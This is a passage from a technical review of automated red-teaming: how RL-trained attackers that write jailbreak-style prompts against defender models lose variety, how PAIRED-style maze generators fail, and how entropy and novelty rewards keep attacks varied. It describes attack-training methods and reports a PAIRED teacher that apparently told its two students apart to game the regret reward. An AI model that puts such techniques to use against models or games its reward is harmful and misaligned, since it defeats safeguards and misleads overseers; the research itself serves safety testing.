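To measure variety, the attacker also writes eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it never trains on. An encoder, a network that turns texts into vectors, places texts with similar meanings close together. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) over all pairs of valid attacks on objective $b$ after update $u$. Diversity retention is then

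$$D(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

where update 0 is the untrained attacker. In one run the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so retention was 0.60. Tava treated retention below 0.75, a loss of a quarter of the initial spread, as the threshold for narrowing. The same test attacks, sent to the untrained defender, measure success, so any change in the success rate comes from the attacker alone.

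### Three runs that ended in the same place

In the first study, all three attackers became much more successful and lost more than a third of their variety. The table gives retention and, in brackets, the share of objectives on which the first attack worked. A round is two attacker updates and one defender update.

| After round | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 (42%) | 0.84 (4%) | 0.79 (35%) |
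| 8 | 0.67 (92%) | 0.77 (38%) | 0.79 (58%) |
| 12 | 0.63 (85%) | 0.61 (58%) | 0.63 (77%) |

Before training, the first attack had worked on 4 percent of the objectives in run 1 and on none in the other two.

In runs 1 and 2, variety rose before it fell. Retention reached 1.41 after a single update in run 1 and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and it reached 1.66 after the second update in run 2. The softmax calculation predicts an early rise when an attacker's most common attacks fail, but noise could also have caused the rise. Only 40 to 82 of the 1,536 attacks succeeded in each of the first three updates, so each update was based on little evidence. Retention also varied more between runs early in training, with a standard deviation of 0.30 over the first two updates and 0.03 over the last four.

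Tava stopped training after seeing that the confidence intervals at update 22 lay below 0.75 in every run, which makes the final intervals somewhat optimistic. But variety declined similarly in the much larger set of training attacks, falling by the last three updates to between 66 and 69 percent of its level in each run's first batch.

Within each run, success and retention moved in opposite directions, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a partly different pattern. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained models, but among the trained models, the more successful ones also wrote more varied attacks. Both patterns can be true because the first was measured within a single attacker over time and the second across different attackers after training.

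### What a frozen defender shows

In the second study, Tava trained three attackers from the same random seed. The first faced a learning defender, as before, and the second faced a defender that never changed. The third also faced a learning defender but trained at half the usual learning rate. Success here is the share of all test attacks that beat the untrained defender.

| Run | Retention at update 12 | Retention at update 24 | Success at update 12 | Success at update 24 | First update with retention below 0.75 |
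|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% | 16 |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% | 10 |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% | 19 |

The retention comparison at update 12 was planned in advance. Tava extended the runs to 24 updates after seeing those results, so the later figures are exploratory.

This attacker lost half its variety in 12 updates against a defender that never changed, so an attacker can narrow without an adapting opponent. The learning defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. By update 24 the two runs had about the same variety, and on a newly sampled set of attacks their order reversed, with variety at 0.516 against the learning defender and 0.562 against the frozen one.

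The length of the delay is uncertain. The three runs of the first study also had a learning defender, and their retention first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, hardly later than in the frozen-defender run. At update 12, their retention was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. If we treat all four runs with a learning defender as draws from one normal distribution, a further run would be as far from their mean as 0.496 about 8 percent of the time. The learning-defender and frozen-defender runs had identical settings through update 2, but their retention already differed by then, at 0.915 and 1.074.

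The learning defender was also a weak opponent. It fitted its training pairs almost perfectly, but 57 to 65 percent of the attacker's training attacks still succeeded against it in the last four updates. The rate against the frozen defender was 51 to 67 percent. We therefore can't learn much from this experiment about a defender that blocks the attacks it has seen.

In the self-play experiments of Liu and colleagues, the defender improved until the attacker's success declined. Averaged over three runs, the variety of attacks fell steadily against a frozen defender, as in Tava's study, but stayed high throughout self-play. A stronger defender may explain the difference from Tava's result. But an adapting defender was not enough by itself, because attacks were least varied in self-play without a private reasoning step before each attack.

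OpenAI had a similar experience with attackers that mostly plant instructions in material another model reads. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports, without giving data, that attackers trained alone were more prone to mode collapse. In preliminary experiments, self-play with a single defender also often ended in mode collapse, while training with many defenders produced more varied attacks. When one attacker was trained against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found for one defender did not always work on the others. The same attacker can therefore learn different attacks for different defenders even when the defenders are not learning.

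In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) made the defender adapt much more strongly. They periodically trained it to refuse the successful prompts found so far and reset the attacker to its starting weights. Variety grew from round to round and levelled off after the fifth. The reset also erases any narrowing in the attacker, so the defender's training may explain only part of the increase.

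Halving the learning rate seems mainly to have slowed the attacker's progress. At update 12 it had kept its variety, but few of its attacks worked. At checkpoints where 40 to 50 percent of attacks worked, average retention was 0.75 for this attacker, 0.93 for the one with a learning defender and 0.68 for the one with a frozen defender. Each average covers at most four checkpoints.

### Where the narrowing comes from

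Tava considered six possible causes:

- The defender learns to block some attacks, which leaves fewer that work.
- Some attacks succeed more often than others even when the defender and judge stay fixed.
- The reward makes successful attacks more common, so they supply more of the next round's successes.
- The random choice of at most 512 attacks for each update favours some kinds of attack.
- A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow region.
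- The measure falls for some other reason, such as longer attacks.

The frozen-defender run shows that the attacker can narrow even when the defender doesn't adapt. The random choice of attacks is also easy to rule out as an explanation, because the variety of the chosen attacks was within 2 percent of that of all valid attacks on the same objectives.

Some updates were very large. The average KL estimate relative to the base model was usually below 3, but it reached 192 and 2,562 in the first two updates of the frozen-defender run, and 979 at update 18 of the run with a learning defender. The estimate grows exponentially with the change in a token's log-probability, so a few tokens can dominate it. For example, the average would be 2,562 if one token in a thousand had become 2.6 million times less probable than under the base model. With half the learning rate, the estimate never exceeded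 1.2 in the first 19 updates, and the attacker still narrowed. Large updates might have made the frozen-defender run start narrowing earlier, but its retention was still above 1 just after the two spikes.

The evidence best fits a combination of two causes: some attacks are more likely to succeed, and the reward reinforces them. In the first study's runs, successful attacks on an objective were closer to each other than valid attacks in general at all 72 updates. In the second study, the ratio of the distance between successful attacks to the distance between valid attacks stayed between 0.70 and 0.93. If success had nothing to do with an attack's content, this ratio would average about 1. GRPO was therefore reinforcing a narrower set of attacks than the attacker was producing, starting from the first update. The 72 comparisons come from only three runs, so they are much weaker evidence than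 72 independent tests.

Success also carried over from one update to the next. For each attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same objective from the previous round. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. The advantage was similar in all three runs, and it did not noticeably shrink after a defender update, even though the defender had just trained on recent successful attacks.

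The narrowing is clearest in the attacks' first words. In the run with a learning defender, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7 to 16 percent of training attacks at updates 7 to 11 and in 83 to 88 percent at the last four updates. The final share was 80 to 92 percent with a frozen defender and 62 to 77 percent with half the learning rate. Attacks on different objectives also became more alike, so the attackers were reusing the same pattern for each.

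This opening had only a modest advantage. Late in the run with a learning defender, attacks that used it succeeded 62 percent of the time and the rest 52 percent. A rough calculation shows how GRPO responds to such a gap. If we treat all attacks as one large group and use round numbers for the opening's share, the average advantages are:

| Updates | Share with the opening | Success with / without it | Advantage with it | Advantage without it |
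|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 12 | 10% | 35% / 21% | +0.30 | −0.03 |
| 19 to 24 | 85% | 62% / 52% | +0.03 | −0.17 |

While the opening is rare, training mainly promotes it. Once it is common, its success rate nearly equals the group average, and training mainly suppresses the alternatives. Measured advantages for attacks with the opening averaged +0.07 to +0.28 at updates 9 to 14 and about zero from update 17, while those for other attacks averaged −0.12 to −0.18 at updates 17 to 21.

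Lone lucky successes can't directly explain the later narrowing, even though GRPO gives them a large weight. In the first study's runs, groups with a single success supplied 45 to 66 percent of the positive advantage over the first three updates but only 2 to 8 percent over the last three.

This evidence is correlational. Tava did not measure whether an update made a fixed set of successful attacks more probable. If reinforcement works as proposed, strategies that are overrepresented among the successes should become more common in the next round. This link was weak or absent in the first study's runs, with rank correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01, but stronger in the second study's, at 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30. Practice could also explain part of the favoured pattern's advantage, since an attacker that keeps writing one pattern may get better at it. And because a single classifier judged every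 attack, the favoured pattern may exploit the classifier's errors instead of a weakness in the defender.

### Measures of variety that disagree

Whether the attackers narrowed also depends on the measure:

| Measure | Change during training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Fell by 30 to 48 percent in the second study | Longer attacks tend to look more alike |
| Shared three-word sequences | No clear change | Misses paraphrases and shared openings |
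| Strategy labels | One strategy took over in some runs only | Misses narrowing within a strategy |

Attacks grew longer during training, from an average of 221 characters to between 311 and 418 in the second study. Even before training, pairs of long attacks were closer in embedding space than pairs of short ones. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the estimate of retention at update 24 rose from 0.552 to 0.68 with a learning defender, from 0.519 to 0.57 with a frozen one and from 0.705 to 0.84 with half the learning rate. This suggests that length accounts for about 29, 11 and 46 percent of the respective declines. These percentages are rough because most trained attacks fell into the longest length band. On newly sampled attacks, the adjustment made almost no difference in the run with a learning defender.

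The attacks' wording did not become less varied. Tava measured the share of distinct three-word sequences that two attacks on the same objective do not have in common. It was 0.95 after the first update and stayed within a few percent of that. It would have fallen if the attacks had become copies of each other. But a shared opening barely changes the measure. Two 60-word attacks that share only their first four words have 2 of 114 distinct sequences in common, which gives a distance of 0.98. Varied wording with converging meaning and openings is what we would expect from strategy-level collapse.

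Word overlap can reveal narrowing in other systems. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, its attacks became more repetitive in both wording and meaning.

Each successful attack gets the strategy label of the nearest of seven short descriptions. In the first study, requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14 to 63 percent of successes across the three runs. By the end, this strategy made up 79 percent of successes in run 1 but only 32 percent in run 3, where three others each had between 17 and 30 percent, although retention was nearly the same in both runs. In one run, the mix of strategies became more balanced while the average distance between attacks with the same label and objective fell from 0.208 to 0.130, so the attacker was narrowing within its strategies, which the labels can't show. The labels also depend on the same encoder as retention,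 so they are not an independent check.

Embeddings are also an imperfect measure because they mostly reflect an attack's topic. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of attacks that shared an objective, a strategy or both. Changing the strategy while keeping the objective fixed lowered the cosine similarity by only 0.07 to 0.13, compared with 0.28 to 0.37 for changing the objective while keeping the strategy fixed. Tava's measure avoids the larger effect by comparing only attacks on the same objective. In the second study, the average distance fell by 0.06 to 0.10, which is similar to the effect of changing the strategy in *CoFiBreak*, although the encoders differ.

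Yun and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Their attackers chose their own topics, and some produced prompts that were far apart in embedding space but concentrated in a few categories of harm. Counting categories revealed this narrowing, but it would not do so in Tava's set-up, where the assigned objective already fixes the category.

### Testing the role of the reward

To test whether the success-only reward causes the narrowing, researchers would have to change only the reward. Tava suggests adding a term that values differences between attacks, or changing the advantages within a group. The advantages could, for example, give successes less weight, since *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that in reasoning models, successes sharpen existing patterns and failures encourage exploration. If retention then rose at the same success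 rate, that would suggest a different reward can preserve variety without weakening the attacker.

In the closest existing experiment, Song and colleagues trained an attacker with GRPO against a frozen defender and gave extra reward for variety, but only to sufficiently effective attacks. Moderate weights on this reward made the attacks more varied. At the weight used in their main system, at least one of five attempts still succeeded on 28 of 30 objectives, but at the largest weight reported, this fell to 22 objectives.

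A reward for variety, however, would push attacks apart whether the success reward, sampling noise or something else had drawn them together, so its success would not identify the cause. Shuffling the success flags at random within each group would be a more direct test. The advantages would keep their sizes but no longer depend on an attack's content. If the attacks narrowed just as much, their differences in success could not be the cause. Both experiments would need several seeds. The variety experiment would also need to measure variety with an encoder that plays no part in the reward, because an attacker can learn to increase a measured distance without changing its strategy.

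## Generators of training environments

Narrowing is easier to detect in a maze than in an attack prompt, because anyone can count a maze's walls and measure its shortest route. Maze generators can also fail through noisy gradients, changing opponents and lost training signals, so all of these failures can occur in one small system. The best-studied example is PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the two-student method of Dennis and colleagues.

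### How PAIRED rewards its teacher

The generator, or teacher, fills a 13-by-13 grid one object at a time, choosing one of 169 cells at each step. It places the student, then the goal, then up to 50 walls. Two students each attempt the finished maze several times. The protagonist is the student that researchers want to train, and the antagonist shows how well another student could do. If $U_m(\pi)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ in maze $m$, the teacher's reward is

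$$U_m(\pi_{\text{antagonist}})-U_m(\pi_{\text{protagonist}}).$$

This difference estimates regret, the gap between the protagonist's reward and the best reward possible in that maze, and is zero in an impossible maze.

The teacher's reward is also highest for the easiest maze that only the antagonist can solve. A student that reaches the goal after $M$ of 250 allowed steps receives $1-0.9M/250$. If the protagonist fails, the teacher therefore earns 0.96 when the antagonist needs 10 steps and 0.64 when it needs 100. Once the protagonist has learned the short mazes, the teacher has to build longer ones to earn anything.

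To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. This also rewards the teacher when the students are equally good. Suppose success pays 1, both students solve a maze with probability $p$, and the antagonist gets two attempts. Its best attempt has an expected reward of $1-(1-p)^2$, so the teacher expects

$$1-(1-p)^2-p=p(1-p),$$

which is largest for mazes that the students solve half the time.

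PAIRED did better than two alternatives on mazes designed by people. Students trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and a harder maze in 18 percent. When the teacher was rewarded only for the student's failures, the figures were 10 and 0 percent. Students trained on random mazes solved neither.

### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret if the three players are at a Nash equilibrium and the teacher and antagonist are jointly playing a best response to the protagonist. They also proved that such a protagonist solves every solvable maze, provided that some policy can do so and that the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure exceeds the spread of rewards within either group. The maze reward doesn't meet the condition on the gap, because rewards range from 0.1 to 1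 for a success and are 0 for a failure. A protagonist that minimizes its worst-case regret could therefore still fail in some solvable mazes.

The joint best response is also a demanding condition. Suppose the teacher always walls off the goal and neither student ever moves. The students can't solve an impossible maze, and the teacher can't create a gap in returns between two students that never move. No player can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and nobody learns. The teacher and antagonist could escape it by switching together to an open maze and a policy that solves it, but each player's gradient is computed with the other players held fixed.

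Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues guarantee only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze. Two students that never move also meet this guarantee. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applies PAIRED to web pages, notes that if the antagonist stops improving, the teacher can't keep training the protagonist. Both guarantees also assume that training reaches an equilibrium, and no theorem shows that it does.

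The way a teacher builds its mazes can by itself stop progress. Dennis and colleagues tried a teacher that went through the grid cell by cell, choosing whether to place the student, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. The longest routes that students learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual teacher. They suspect that the untrained teacher built mostly impossible mazes, but the mazes may instead have been too easy. Each new placement moves the student or goal to the current cell, so a teacher acting at random would leave them only about four cells apart in scanning order.

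### Why the teacher learns badly

Mediratta and colleagues attribute PAIRED's poor results to how hard it is for the teacher to learn. By their count, the teacher must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward, and this reward depends on two students that are both changing. In their mazes with a budget of 25 walls, the teacher makes 27 placements with 169 choices each, or about $10^{60}$ possible sequences. All 27 placements share one reward, which makes the gradient noisy, as it does when a long text receives a single reward.

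The teacher's entropy collapsed during training, and its mazes became sparse and often empty. Under Dennis and colleagues' rules, placing a wall on an occupied cell has no effect. A teacher that chose 25 cells at random would place about 23 walls, but one that kept choosing the same few cells would leave the grid almost empty. We would therefore expect sparse mazes from a narrow policy. Both students did about equally well in these mazes, so the teacher had little difference in performance to learn from.

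In car racing, the teacher chooses 12 points that define a track. The protagonist fell behind the antagonist and never recovered. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler, but the antagonist still drove them well and the protagonist did not. The teacher's reward depended on the gap between the two students, so it kept earning reward for easy tracks while the protagonist stayed stuck. In theory, the protagonist should have learned those tracks and forced the teacher to build harder ones.

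Dennis and colleagues tried a version in which the students could swap roles, with the antagonist being whichever student currently did better, and another with a whole population of students. Both produced less complex mazes than the fixed antagonist did.

### Selecting and editing levels

A method can also find useful levels, such as mazes or tracks, without training a generator. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, developed Robust PLR, short for robust prioritized level replay. It alternates between two activities:

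1. It creates a random level, lets the student attempt it without learning from it, and stores the level if its estimated regret is high.
2. It picks a stored level with high estimated regret, trains the student on it and updates the estimate.

The usual estimate is the positive value loss, which averages how far the student's results exceeded its value network's predictions and counts shortfalls as zero.

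Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for training only on stored levels, even though this seems wasteful. If returns span a range $B$ and a share $q$ of training uses random levels, the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within $2Bq$ of the best possible. For returns between 0 and 1 and $q=0.5$, this limit is 1, which no policy's regret could exceed anyway. At $q=0$, the student minimizes its worst-case regret. As with PAIRED, the guarantee applies only if training reaches equilibrium.

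Replay worked much better than PAIRED in practice. Well before 250 million steps, a student trained with replay significantly outperformed a PAIRED student trained for 3 billion. Jiang and colleagues also stored and replayed levels generated by a PAIRED teacher. This improved on plain PAIRED, but in car racing it still did worse than training on random tracks.

Random search doesn't train a teacher, so it has no teacher gradient to estimate and can't lose teacher entropy. It can also change the training levels as soon as their scores change, but it depends on useful levels being common enough to find. If a share $f$ of random levels is useful, finding one takes about $1/f$ attempts on average, which soon becomes impractical when useful levels require a rare combination of features.

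ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) makes this search more efficient by reusing levels it has already found. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which starts with empty rooms and makes small random edits to stored high-regret levels, such as adding or removing a wall. ACCEL keeps an edited level only if its regret is also high. On mazes of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than those in training, the student succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for replay. On a walking task with difficult terrain, the student reached close to 75 percent of optimal performance, almost three times the result for replay.

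ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. One extra wall can break this assumption by blocking the only route, but ACCEL then discards the edit, losing only the attempts used to score it. Storing levels also protects against forgetting. A buffer of 4,000 mazes keeps an old design as long as its score stays high, whereas a teacher can lose a design by no longer sampling it. Still, Parker-Holder and colleagues did not actively encourage variety, and they expect that larger design spaces will require doing so.

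### Repairing the trained teacher

Mediratta and colleagues tested two fixes. The first gives the teacher and both students an entropy bonus. The second, imitation, adds a KL penalty that pulls the protagonist's policy toward the antagonist's. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist. The maze columns below give mean solved rates on 12 test mazes, and the last column gives the mean return on 20 copies of Formula One tracks.

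| Method | Mazes, 25-wall budget | Mazes, 0–60 walls | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
| One-way imitation | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| Two-way imitation | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| Bonus and one-way imitation | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
| Bonus and two-way imitation | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |
| Best method without a trained teacher | 0.64 (Robust PLR) | 0.61 (ACCEL) | 531 (Robust PLR) |

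The entropy bonus is the only single change that helped in all three settings. This supports the diagnosis of entropy collapse but doesn't prove it, because the students also received a bonus and may have benefited from exploring more themselves.

The benefit of imitation is less consistent. On the 25-wall mazes, imitation alone didn't help, probably because the students already performed alike and had little to copy. Imitation also closes the gap that provides the teacher's reward. Adding one-way imitation to the entropy bonus helped on these mazes and hurt in car racing, while two-way imitation had the opposite effects, with no way to know in advance which version to use.

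On the 25-wall mazes, the best repaired teacher scores 0.59 ± 0.06 and Robust PLR scores 0.64 ± 0.03 over five seeds, which is too close to separate them. Mediratta and colleagues label the ranges as standard deviations, but many of the ranges on individual results look like standard errors. One example is 0.2 ± 0.2, which matches the mean and standard error of one perfect seed and four complete failures. They also chose their settings using three of the 12 test mazes. Without those three, the order stays the same, with scores of 0.23 for PAIRED, 0.48 with the bonus, 0.58 with the bonus and one-way imitation, and 0.63 for Robust PLR.

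### Is reinforcement learning the wrong optimizer?

PAIRED's trouble might come from using reinforcement learning to train the teacher. To test this, Mediratta and colleagues replaced the teacher with ACCEL's random editor and kept the two students. On mazes with 0 to 60 walls, this version had a solve rate of 0.50 ± 0.14, compared with 0.21 ± 0.07 for plain PAIRED and 0.52 ± 0.13 for PAIRED with an entropy bonus. Using an average that excludes the top and bottom quarters of results, they conclude that editing did worse than the bonus, but the plain means are nearly equal.

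A random editor therefore improved on plain PAIRED about as much as an entropy bonus did, so reinforcement learning was still a viable way to build mazes. The published settings gave the teacher no entropy bonus. On the walking task, editing beat plain PAIRED but did not beat ACCEL. Mediratta and colleagues list no entropy-bonus settings for the trained teacher on that task, so the comparison doesn't show whether a better-tuned teacher could have done as well.

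The choice of optimizer also can't explain why ACCEL did better than the edited version of PAIRED, since both make random edits. ACCEL trains one student and scores levels by positive value loss, while the edited version was meant to use the gap between two students. In a later test with ten seeds, adding one-way imitation to the edited version raised its solved rate to 0.79 ± 0.04, close to ACCEL's 0.75 ± 0.03. Adding an entropy bonus as well lowered the rate to 0.61.

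### Which generators researchers use now

Recent work still relies mostly on carefully selected random levels. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) uses ACCEL as a main baseline because of its leading performance. *DiscoGen* (2026), a system that generates research tasks for AI, uses Sampling for Learnability as its starting method for environment design. This method scores a large batch of random levels and trains the student on a mixture of high-scoring and random ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also selects levels by learnability, because computing exact regret requires knowing the optimal policy.

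Learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate on a level, so the method avoids levels that give the student no learning signal.

Learned generators have caught up in some grid worlds. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) first tested a teacher that builds the whole maze before the student enters. It did substantially worse than every other method, including random mazes, which they attribute to a lack of variety. The teacher was not PAIRED with both of Mediratta and colleagues' repairs, so this result doesn't directly conflict with theirs.

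Mead and colleagues then built DEGen, in which the teacher creates each part of the maze only when the student is about to see it. The teacher gets a reward after each part, based on the student's next steps, instead of one reward for the whole maze. It also never builds parts the student doesn't visit, which would only add noise to its gradient.

On ordinary 13-by-13 mazes, DEGen learned more slowly than replay at first but ended with about the same performance. It did better than replay and ACCEL when a locked door blocked the way and the student had to find a key. Its lead grew on 17-by-17 and 21-by-21 grids, as expected if mazes that need the key become harder to find by chance.

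DEGen takes about four times as long to train, but Mead and colleagues compared methods after equal numbers of student updates. Replay might therefore do better if given the same computing time, for instance by scoring more random mazes. DEGen also requires knowing which part of the level determines what the student sees next, which is simple in a grid but difficult for a real robot.

### Exploiting the regret reward

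A trained teacher can raise its reward by exploiting errors in the regret estimate. Suppose success pays 1, failure pays 0, and some policy always solves the level, so the true regret is $1-p$. At the start of an attempt, the expected positive value loss is $p(1-v)$, where $v$ is the value network's prediction. If the network knows the student's chances on that level, then $v=p$ and the score equals learnability. But a student that sees only nearby cells may not be able to tell levels apart, so $v$ may be the same for all of them. For $v=0.5$, the scores are:

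| Success rate | True regret | Learnability | Positive value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Positive value loss then gives the highest score to the easiest level. Mead and colleagues criticize it for favoring levels the student already solves, and they got poor results when a generator optimized the existing estimates directly. Replay is less vulnerable to errors in the estimates because it only chooses among random levels, while a trained teacher can keep moving toward levels where they are wrong.

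Their own estimate, maximised negative advantage, compares the student's results with the highest value its network predicted during the attempt. A student that reaches a promising position and then fails produces a high score. A level the student has never solved scores zero, which stops the teacher from earning reward by building impossible levels but also excludes solvable ones that are still too hard. The new estimate also improved replay. On the key-and-door mazes, replay did extremely poorly with the old estimates, but with the new one it was second only to DEGen.

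PAIRED's use of two students allows another exploit, which Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED on a robot-control task in which the teacher changed the resistance of the robot's joints during each attempt. The teacher appeared to tell the students apart, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist, and training failed. Dennis and colleagues never fully determined how the teacher distinguished the students, but the two may have begun to move differently, so that the teacher could identify them from the robot's state. The antagonist could also have helped by returning to states that the teacher recognized.

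This collusion removes PAIRED's protection against impossible tasks, which depends on both students facing the same one. If the teacher can give the antagonist task $m$ and the protagonist task $m'$, its reward becomes

$$U_m(\pi_{\text{antagonist}})-U_{m'}(\pi_{\text{protagonist}}),$$

and it can be large even if the students have identical skills. The teacher only has to make $m$ trivial and $m'$ impossible.

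Dennis and colleagues ruled this out in their hopper experiment by showing the teacher only the time step, not the robot's state, and applying the same forces to both students. Their teacher kept the task feasible, while a teacher rewarded only for the robot's failure drove the robot's reward to zero after reaching full strength. Because the teacher in this design can't see the robot's state, it can't respond to what the robot is doing. Giving both students the same environment also doesn't prevent the car-racing failure, in which both students drove the same tracks and the teacher was rewarded for a real difference in skill.

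## Methods that keep attacks varied

Suppose one family of attacks, A, succeeds 62 percent of the time and another, B, succeeds 52 percent of the time. Tava measured a gap of about this size late in training between attacks with the favoured opening and the rest. A generator that maximizes expected reward uses only A. An even mix of A and B would succeed 57 percent of the time, five percentage points less than A alone. Researchers have tried to keep attacks varied by making word choices more random, rewarding new attacks, training the generator to sample in proportion to reward, and storing attacks in an archive outside the generator.

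### Randomness in the choice of tokens

An entropy bonus rewards the generator for producing many different texts, even if they all use the same kind of attack. With a bonus of weight $\tau$ on whole texts, the best policy gives a family with $N$ equally good wordings and success rate $r$ a share proportional to $N e^{r/\tau}$. Suppose family A's success rate is 0.1 higher than family B's. At $\tau=0.1$, A gets 73 percent of the output if both families have the same number of wordings, and 96 percent if A has ten times as many. With a KL penalty of weight 0.005, B almost disappears unless the reference model strongly favours it.

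*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these settings on a small attacker that added words to film reviews to make another model continue them offensively. A stronger KL penalty made the attacks more varied but less effective. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, added some variety. An entropy bonus slightly increased the distance between attacks in embedding space but did not reduce their overlap in wording.

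Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two more elaborate methods on AdvGRPO's attacker. The first was an adaptive entropy bonus on the first five tokens of each attack, where they expected the attacker to choose its strategy. The bonus applied only when average token entropy was below 2 nats, and its weight rose from 0.01 toward a chosen maximum as the attacker's reward fell below 0.8. The second method, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), instead estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy and rescales the updates so that the two effects cancel.

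They trained one attacker with each method and one with neither, for 200 steps each, and sampled eight attacks per test objective:

| | No entropy control | Adaptive bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered their success rate by about 10 points. It was also hard to tune. With a maximum weight of 0.1, entropy stayed moderate, but at 0.15 it exploded and the attacks became incoherent. The adaptive rule may have contributed, because incoherent attacks earn little reward and a low reward increases the bonus. The bonus is also weakest when the attacker already has an attack that works, which is when its attacks tend to become less varied.

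OPEFO kept entropy stable, but it had little to correct, since its rescaling never exceeded about 12 percent. The attacker still used the same fictional framing almost every time. With the entropy bonus, the stated setting varied more, but the attacks still used a small set of fictional or professional scenarios. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the training signal has to distinguish between strategies, not between tokens.

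### Rewards for new attacks

A novelty reward pays the generator for differing from its earlier attacks. Hong and colleagues added two such terms to the usual objective, alongside a KL penalty and an entropy bonus:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x)+\lambda_1 B_{\text{wording}}(x)+\lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)\big].$$

$B_{\text{wording}}$ falls as an attack shares more word sequences with attacks generated earlier in training, and $B_{\text{meaning}}$ falls as its embedding becomes more similar to theirs. Repeating an attack therefore lowers its value, even when the opponent is frozen.

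The two-family example shows how sensitive this is to the weight. Suppose the bonus is $\lambda$ times the share of recent attacks that came from other families. If A's share is $p$, the two families earn the same total when

$$0.62+\lambda(1-p)=0.52+\lambda p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\tfrac12+\frac{0.05}{\lambda}.$$

The generator settles on 60 percent A at $\lambda=0.5$ and uses only A at $\lambda=0.1$ or less. Above $\lambda=1.14$, it also sends attacks that never work, because the reward for novelty exceeds the reward for success. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments but warn that the right weights may depend on the model and task.

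In their experiments, the novelty rewards produced attacks that were as effective as those from ordinary reinforcement learning and more varied by both measures. Against models trained to follow instructions, the attacks were also more effective, which Hong and colleagues attribute to better exploration. However, they measured variety over all attacks generated during training, so an attacker that moved from one narrow kind of attack to the next would still score well. Kwon and colleagues instead sampled 1,024 attacks from trained attackers, and the successful ones formed only 4 clusters with novelty rewards and 3 with plain PPO. The two studies also used different models and data, so the difference in how they measured variety may explain only part of the disagreement.

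Novelty rewards can also lead a generator to the judge's mistakes, because any error it hasn't yet exploited counts as new. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that led a safety-trained Llama 2 model to give replies that a classifier labeled toxic. The four examples they print are ordinary questions with stiff but harmless replies, one of which the classifier rated 94 percent likely to be toxic.

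In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave an attacker a different goal for each attempt, with a grader written for that goal. The attacker then made several attempts in a row, with access to its earlier ones, and earned reward for succeeding in a different way from before.

To compare methods of attack instead of topics, they removed from each embedding the directions that the goals themselves span. If $\phi_s(x_t)$ is what remains for attempt $t$, the novelty reward for attempt $T$ is

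$$1-\max_{t<T}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_s(x_t),\phi_s(x_T)\big),$$

where sim is cosine similarity. Beutel and colleagues multiplied this by the success reward rather than adding the two, so a failed attack earns little however new it is, and a copy earns little however well it works. They also had to penalize length, because the attacker could raise its novelty reward by padding attacks with arbitrary text.

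They trained three attackers with each method and used a general moderation classifier to judge success. Higher variety figures mean more varied attacks:

| Method | Variety | Variety of style | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
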